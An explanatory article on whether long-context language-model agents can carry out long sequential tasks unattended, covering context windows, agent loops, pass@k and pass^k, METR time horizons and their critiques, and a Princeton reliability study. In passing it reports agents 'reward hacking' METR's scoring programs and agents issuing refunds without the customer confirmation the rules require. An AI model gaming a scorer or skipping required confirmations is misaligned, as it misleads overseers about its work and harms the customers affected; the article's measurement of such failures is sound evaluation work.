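# Whether long-context language models can be relied on to carry out long sequential tasks on their own

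## What long contexts, agents and reliability mean

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and generates a continuation of it. The leading models can take in the equivalent of several novels at once. Developers also connect models to tools, so that the text a model produces can trigger a database search, a file change or a payment. Together, these abilities let a company give a model a job of several hundred steps to carry out without supervision. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether companies should do this, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use words like "can" and "reliable" to mean different things.

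Suppose a firm uses a language model to process invoices from its suppliers. For each one, the model has to read the invoice, look up the matching order, compare the amounts, pay if they agree or query the supplier if they don't, and record the result. This is a sequential task, meaning that later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If the model looks up the wrong order, the comparison will be unreliable, and so will the decision to pay.

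### Tokens and the context window

Models handle text in tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of long words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* says a token is about four characters for Gemini models, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, counting both input and output, as the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Google's *Long context* compares the window to short-term memory. Both are limited in size, but human memory fades, whereas a model receives everything inside the window word for word and nothing outside it.

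As of December 2026, the leading models have context windows of about 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for all four of its latest models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 up to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The third-party guide AI Toolbox reports 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. According to Google, a million tokens can hold about eight average English novels or 50,000 lines of code.

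Long context windows are recent. OpenAI's GPT-1 had a window of 512 tokens in 2018, about a page of prose, and GPT-3 had 2,048 two years later, according to Rickard's *The Context Length Observation*. GPT-4 started at 8,192 in 2023. Google's *What is a long context window?* describes an increase from 32,000 tokens to 1 million with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calculated that the longest windows had grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. In its data, which run to June 2025, the longest window is that of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, at 10 million tokens. Among the leading models, growth has since stopped at about 1 million tokens, and the last of them reached that length in 2026. As late as February of that year, *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) listed 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 400,000 for GPT-5.2.

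### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To pay an invoice, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, checks and stopping rules. An agent is a language model that this software runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. An older, wider definition in artificial intelligence covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) treats a system as more "agentic" when the model determines the order of the steps and when the system needs less supervision. By these criteria, an accounting program that always runs the same five steps and calls a model only to read the scanned page is barely an agent.

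Bolin sets out the loop as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. With invoices it would go like this:

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt, consisting of standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the request ("process the invoices in this folder"), and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns a tool call: open invoice 1. The scaffold runs the call and appends the result to the prompt. The invoice asks for €480 for 40 boxes of paper.
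3. The scaffold sends the whole prompt again, now longer. The model returns a call to look up the order, and the scaffold appends the order record: 40 boxes at €11.50, so €460.
4. Both amounts are now in the prompt. They differ by €20, and the model returns a message to the supplier in place of a payment. The scaffold sends the message and appends the confirmation.
5. The model returns a call to record invoice 1 as queried. The scaffold appends the ledger's reply, and the loop goes on to invoice 2.

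The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the entire record of actions and results each time. This record is the agent's history, and it is the only thing connecting invoice 40 to invoice 12 unless the agent looks something up again. The total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, as Bolin concedes, although reusing earlier computation keeps the amount of computation closer to proportional to the length.

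Long windows matter here because they let an agent keep more of its history in view. If each invoice adds 2,000 tokens to that history (the invoice, the order, any message, the ledger entry and the model's own reasoning), the original GPT-4 would have run out of room during the fifth invoice, while GPT-6 Astra could take in about 460. If a supplier sends invoice 12 again as invoice 300, an agent with the first copy still in its window could notice the duplicate. Google says more generally that agents use text to keep track of what they have done and what they still have to do, and that too little information limits their reliability.

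The model may not use the first copy even when it is in the window. Performance often declines as the text gets longer, which Zeng and colleagues call "context rot", and even Google advises developers to leave out tokens that the model does not need.

A long enough job will fill any context window. The crudest remedy is to cut off the oldest text. Codex instead uses compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter stand-in once the number of tokens passes a threshold. In an early version, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. The current version also carries over an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's internal representation of the conversation. Both methods let the agent continue but lose detail. For example, the summary "invoices 1 to 400 processed, 12 queried" may be accurate, but it wouldn't help the agent spot a duplicate of invoice 12. To do that, the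 agent would need to have kept a good ledger and to consult it.

### Answering questions and acting in sequence

Most long-context tests do not run the model in a loop. In static question answering, the tester gives the model all the material at once and grades a single answer. In the simplest version, the model has to find one fact, the "needle", hidden in a long text. Google reports about 99% accuracy with a single needle and lower accuracy with several. Models have improved quickly on static tests. Epoch AI found that the input length at which the best models reach 80% accuracy on two long-context benchmarks rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to mid-2025.

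A static version of the invoice job would paste 300 invoices and 300 orders into one prompt and ask which of them disagree. If the model gets invoice 12 wrong, it loses a mark, and nothing else changes. If an agent working in the loop misreads order 5107 as 5170 at invoice 12, it pays against the wrong order, and the ledger marks 5170 as settled. When the genuine invoice for order 5170 arrives as invoice 40, the agent rejects it, reasoning correctly from a false record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that agents are harder to test than chatbots partly because they change their surroundings as they go, and mistakes "can propagate and compound".

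Acting also gives a model chances to correct mistakes that a single answer does not. The bank may reject the payment, or the supplier may complain, and either result enters the history, where the model can respond to it. So one cannot tell without testing whether a given model will do better or worse in the loop than on the static test.

Another difference, which Zeng and colleagues stress, is that an agent usually starts out knowing little about its environment and has to work out what to look for. A static test supplies the second page of the order, which shows the discount. An agent that reads well will still compare the wrong amounts if it never opens that page.

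### Once, nearly every time, and unattended

If the agent has handled one invoice correctly, somebody might report that it "can process invoices". This could mean that the agent is able to do the task, that it does the task nearly every time, or that the firm can let it work without anyone reviewing its actions before they take effect. One success is enough to show that the agent is able to do the task. Developers usually advertise only this kind of ability. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* promotes the earlier Claude Fable 5 for "days-long, complex, and asynchronous tasks", but gives no figure for how often the model finishes them.

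A claim about how often a model succeeds requires a definition of success and repeated attempts, because the model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic recommends judging success by the final state of the environment. An agent may report that it has paid an invoice, but the attempt succeeds only if the transfer exists in the bank's records. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, usually with one attempt per task.

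Two other measures use the same attempts but can lead to opposite conclusions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used it to grade programs written by a model, where automatic tests pick out the program that works and failed attempts waste only computing time. With enough attempts, even a weak system can score well. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Pass@k is the wrong measure for paying invoices, because a firm that needs eight attempts to make one correct payment has also made seven incorrect ones.

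Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which meet the same request again and again. If an agent has the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

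At *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, the second formula gives 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so an agent that succeeds nine times in ten has about a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. The last column below shows the chance of a hundred in a row.

| Chance on each attempt | At least one success in 8 (pass@8) | 8 successes in 8 (pass^8) | 100 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | practically 0 |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% | 0.003% |
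| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

In practice nobody knows *p*, so Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from *n* attempts at each task, of which *c* succeed. For each task they take the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contain only successes, and they average over tasks:

$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

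A single failure can sharply change the pass^8 estimate for any one task. Ten successes in ten trials give an estimate of 100%, and nine give 20%. Only the average over many tasks is very informative.

Assuming an equal chance of success every time can lead to a large underestimate of pass^8. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks at one attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 2%. GPT-4o probably succeeded nearly always on some tasks and failed nearly always on others. Similarly, an agent with a 90% success rate could have a pass^8 anywhere from 43%, if its failures are random, to 90%, if it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. A firm would much prefer the second kind of agent, because if the failures all turned out to be invoices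 in foreign currencies, for example, a clerk could handle those.

Even an excellent pass^k doesn't establish that an agent can be relied on to work unattended. An agent that errs on one invoice in ten, always by sending an honest supplier a needless query, is probably safer to leave alone than one that errs on one in a thousand but pays €400,000 to a fraudster when it does. Scores can also miss what matters to the firm. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass their test after issuing a refund without the customer's confirmation, which the rules require. Conversely, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

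Developers' own advice separates what a model is allowed to do alone from what it is able to do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers a sample instruction that tells the model to carry on by itself unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible, and another that tells it to complete all the preparation before asking for approval. An invoice agent following these instructions would match and record hundreds of invoices on its own, then ask for approval before paying them.

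An agent is reliable to the degree that it succeeds repeatedly, still succeeds when conditions change slightly, fails predictably, and causes limited harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into twelve measures and is a main source for the view that it lags behind ability. Others hold that models already work alone and are improving fast. They rely chiefly on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A third camp holds that reliability comes from the system around the model, so it can't be judged from the model alone. The three camps disagree about whether answering questions about long texts predicts success in acting, whether performance holds as an agent's own history grows, whether errors accumulate with every step, and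 whether success on tests carries over to unattended real work.

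## The view that models already work alone and are improving fast

People who hold this view often came to it by watching forecasts fail, including their own. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, predicted the best model's time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. Her middle guess was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Weeks later, METR measured about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. "My forecasts for software engineering capabilities already feel much too conservative," Cotra (2026) wrote that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected.

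In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

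The laboratories make the stronger claim that their models now speed up AI research itself. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it stated that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, which is AI progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, judging from the public version of a METR investigation. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". But a laboratory can double its pace while its researchers still assign the work and review the results, so this is better evidence of fast progress than of models working alone.

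Cotra also argues that task length might not hold agents back for much longer. An hour of debugging is hard to split between several people, because each step depends on the exact state of the code after the last one. A month-long project divides fairly well, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always has to be divided. She thinks many large software projects look like "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning pieces to others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. Doing 80-hour tasks consistently is also a stricter condition than METR's headline measure, which requires success only half the time.

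### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from a second to 30 hours, and each comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid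 human times and uses an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

METR then runs each model as an agent, usually six times per task. The agent works without help until it finishes or reaches a token or time limit. Reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

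The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, of success against the logarithm of human time. In an equivalent form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

For each model, METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The 50% time horizon is *h*, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which roughly reproduce METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate is 82% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The formula assumes that doubling a task's length always cuts the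 odds of success by the same factor, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and followed the fitted curve. So an agent tends to fail repeatedly on particular tasks, as GPT-4o probably did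 in customer service. Outcomes were less consistent on the longest tasks. Of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved four in every run, ten in some runs and five in none.

METR's definition of a task also matters for the firm with the invoices. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them out. Similarly, 300 invoices at five minutes each would take a clerk 25 hours, but they are mostly a five-minute task done 300 times, with only an occasional duplicate or shared order linking them. A 27-hour horizon shows that a model can do much harder work than this, but not that it can process all 300 invoices without a mistake.

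### From minutes to days

METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and remeasured many earlier models. The table shows its results on the larger suite. It includes GPT-4 for historical comparison and uses Cotra's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
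| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

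The 12-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. If they were comparable, they would show little more than one doubling in nine months. For the same reason, the November result doesn't settle how accurate Cotra's forecasts were. Taken at face value, 27 hours is slightly above the January guess that she abandoned as too low, and far below 100 hours.

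The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 is about seven months. In January 2026, it calculated 131 days for the period since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older task suite, and 89 days for the period since 2024. The November estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Horizons have grown faster in recent years than over the whole period, but these estimates don't show that growth is still speeding up.

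Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, against 12 hours at 50%. GPT-5's was 25 minutes on METR's original suite, against 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) relayed in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, set out to show how poorly benchmark horizons match real work. He inferred horizons for the models of autumn 2026 from their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the internal horizons as 16 and 9 minutes, which puts the inferred ones at about nine and six hours.

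The 80% horizon also comes from the curve fitted to find the 50% horizon. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve can become shallower and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model got no worse at anything.

### Objections to the measure

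METR is least sure how long people take on the longest tasks, which now matter most. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. METR reckons that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks that appear longest will often be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's tentative correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

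*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published under a pseudonym on 29 November 2026, carries the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through to the final results. This widens the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the November figure of 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62 hours. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

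The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. The rate would change only if the error differed between long and short tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR hasn't published the data needed to test this.

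The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered results were strictly better, but the curve could be steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Using only METR's private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to just over seven hours. METR suspects that this drop reflects the influence of a few optimisation tasks at which the model excels, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

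Nguyen and Fithian test the assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for models by the same amount. They use item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is from who gets it right. They apply it to 26 models and METR's 228 tasks, then compare each task's estimated difficulty with its human time. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but it barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is on average hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

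This weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the top of it by February 2025. The growth from one hour to 12 hours was in the range where human time predicts difficulty well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. But they warn that the same relationship isn't guaranteed to hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, which forecasts such as Cotra's now include.

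*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to METR's results and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. The horizon also doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calls METR's method "useful and robust" as a description, but points out that the logistic curve is a convenient shape and not a theory of how reasoning breaks down. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) adds that horizon curves alone can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. This is a serious gap for unattended work, because a firm running an agent needs to know whether failure is more likely at step 200 than at step 20.

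*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR understates progress. People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed 50% or 80% success rate may be the wrong standard. The paper instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people makes sense for an employer, but the 1.9-month figure deserves little weight because it depends on where the model's and the testers' reliability curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either moves the crossing point a long way.

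### Runs that lasted days

Some evidence for this view comes from individual results rather than fitted curves. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of its keys, and because each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, forgery takes much less work. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

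In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. *The Quantum Insider* reported that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

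These cases show that models can contribute to difficult research over several days and reach a correct result. The proof is better evidence that they can work alone, since a researcher took part in the attack on HAWK. Neither case includes a success rate, and companies seldom publish their failed runs, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts such a result takes. The number hardly matters to a mathematician, because Lean easily rejects a wrong proof and the team can try again. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is therefore a fair measure for proofs, but not for tasks such as paying invoices, where a wrong attempt can't always be discarded.

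### Tasks that need judgment

For its November report, METR added tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts differ on how bad the evaluation designs were. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says METR's staff considered none of them useful. Faisal says none was good enough for METR to use, which is milder, since a design can contain useful ideas and still need too much work. Both report that METR calls Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If all of this is right, METR's bar is lower than the standard it would apply to an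 evaluation for its own research. Models are still improving at this kind of work, but they started further behind.

Newsroom America attributes the difference largely to training. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check success immediately, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. If this explanation is correct, the time horizon overstates models' general ability, because METR calculates it from automatically scored tasks, which are the easiest to train models on. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also found that agents did worse on messier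 tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did the scoring.

An invoice agent would do both kinds of work. The firm can check automatically whether an amount matches an order, but the agent has to judge whether to believe a supplier's explanation for a €20 difference, and the firm may not learn for months whether it judged well. The time horizon is of little use for assessing such decisions. METR has only a few judgment tasks so far, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

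## The view that reliability lags behind ability

A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, but not whether it fails on the same tasks every time or how much damage its failures cause. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton think the answers to these questions determine whether an agent can work alone. Their paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, contains the most detailed measurements supporting the view that reliability lags behind ability. They conclude that two years of large gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability.

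How much unreliability matters depends on whether a person checks the output before it is used. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before accepting it, so a bad one is only annoying. When an agent pays invoices unattended, nobody checks the payments first. The researchers judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

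### Four dimensions of reliability

The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft against a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, rather than on average performance. The Princeton team looked for what such standards have in common across aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries, and arrived at four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

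Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The main measure is outcome consistency. If an agent attempts each task several times, and *p* is the share of its runs on a given task that succeed, then

$$\text{outcome consistency}=\text{average of }(2p-1)^2\text{ over all tasks}.$$

Two agents that both succeed half the time can score differently on this measure. Suppose half the invoices are domestic and half are foreign, and the first agent always processes the domestic ones correctly and the foreign ones incorrectly. Its chance of success on each invoice, *p*, is either 1 or 0, the square is 1 in both cases, and the agent scores 1. The second agent has an even chance on every invoice, so *p* is 0.5 and it scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the score doesn't depend on whether the repeated outcome is good.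 Three further measures compare an agent's runs by the kinds of action it takes, the order in which it takes them, and the time and money it uses.

An agent's robustness is the share of its success rate that it keeps when conditions change. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks as originally worded and on 60% of the same tasks reworded, its robustness to rewording is 60/80, or 0.75. The other two robustness measures apply the same ratio to technical faults and changes in data formats.

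Predictability concerns how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches the success rate on average, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, and assigning ratings at random would give 0.5. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every invoice and gets 80% of them right has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help the firm choose which invoices to check. The third measure, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination.

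Safety has a narrow meaning here. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the runs with a violation. It gives each a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high harm, and subtracts the average weight from 1. The overall safety score is

$$1-(1-\text{compliance})\times(1-\text{harm severity}),$$

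so an agent loses points in proportion to both how often it breaks rules and how badly.

The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall reliability score. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the remaining 1% could still get a high average score.

### How the researchers tested 15 models

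The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Each attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions, each with one checkable answer, that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answer keys.

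According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so that differences between runs came mainly from the computing hardware and software. They then repeated the tasks under altered conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors but the same meaning. In other runs, the researchers changed the format of the data, for example by turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" or renaming a field. After an agent finished a task, they showed it its whole history and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

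A program simulated technical faults by intercepting each tool call and, with a probability of 0.2, producing a timeout, a server error or one of five other failures. In the paper's pseudocode, the program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment ran as the pseudocode describes, agents received an error on only about 2% of calls, which made the test gentler than the 20% failure rate suggests.

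### What improved and what did not

The research team publishes its scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table compares three pairs of older and newer models on GAIA, using data from the tracker's *Benchmark* and *Provider* pages.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
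| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, yet its results were hardly more repeatable. Google's models became more consistent in their results but less consistent in how they reached them. The score for taking actions in the same order fell from 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all 15 models, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that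 a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs.

Robustness to rewording improved in all three pairs, but it still varies more between models than robustness to technical faults or format changes, where most models score close to 1. The agents rarely encountered faults, so their high scores for technical faults are weak evidence that they handle them well.

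Calibration also improved in every pair, and the researchers count it among the clearest gains of recent models. Some of this gain may not reflect better self-knowledge. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time with a calibration score of 0.73, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 succeeded 79.5% of the time and scored 0.89. The researchers found that all models were overconfident on τ-bench. If these two were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence must have been about 88% and 91%. GPT-5.5 would then be better calibrated mostly because it succeeded more often while stating nearly the same confidence as GPT-5.2.

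Discrimination got worse on GAIA in all three pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57, which means its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones little better than chance. A firm that reviewed only the agent's least confident answers would therefore catch few more mistakes than by reviewing a random sample. Discrimination may have worsened because newer models have stopped making the obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to notice. The researchers see a general improvement on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, up from GPT-5.2's 0.57. The simulated customer's reactions may help there, because a complaint signals that something has gone wrong. But the two newer Gemini models did no better on τ-bench than the ones they replaced.

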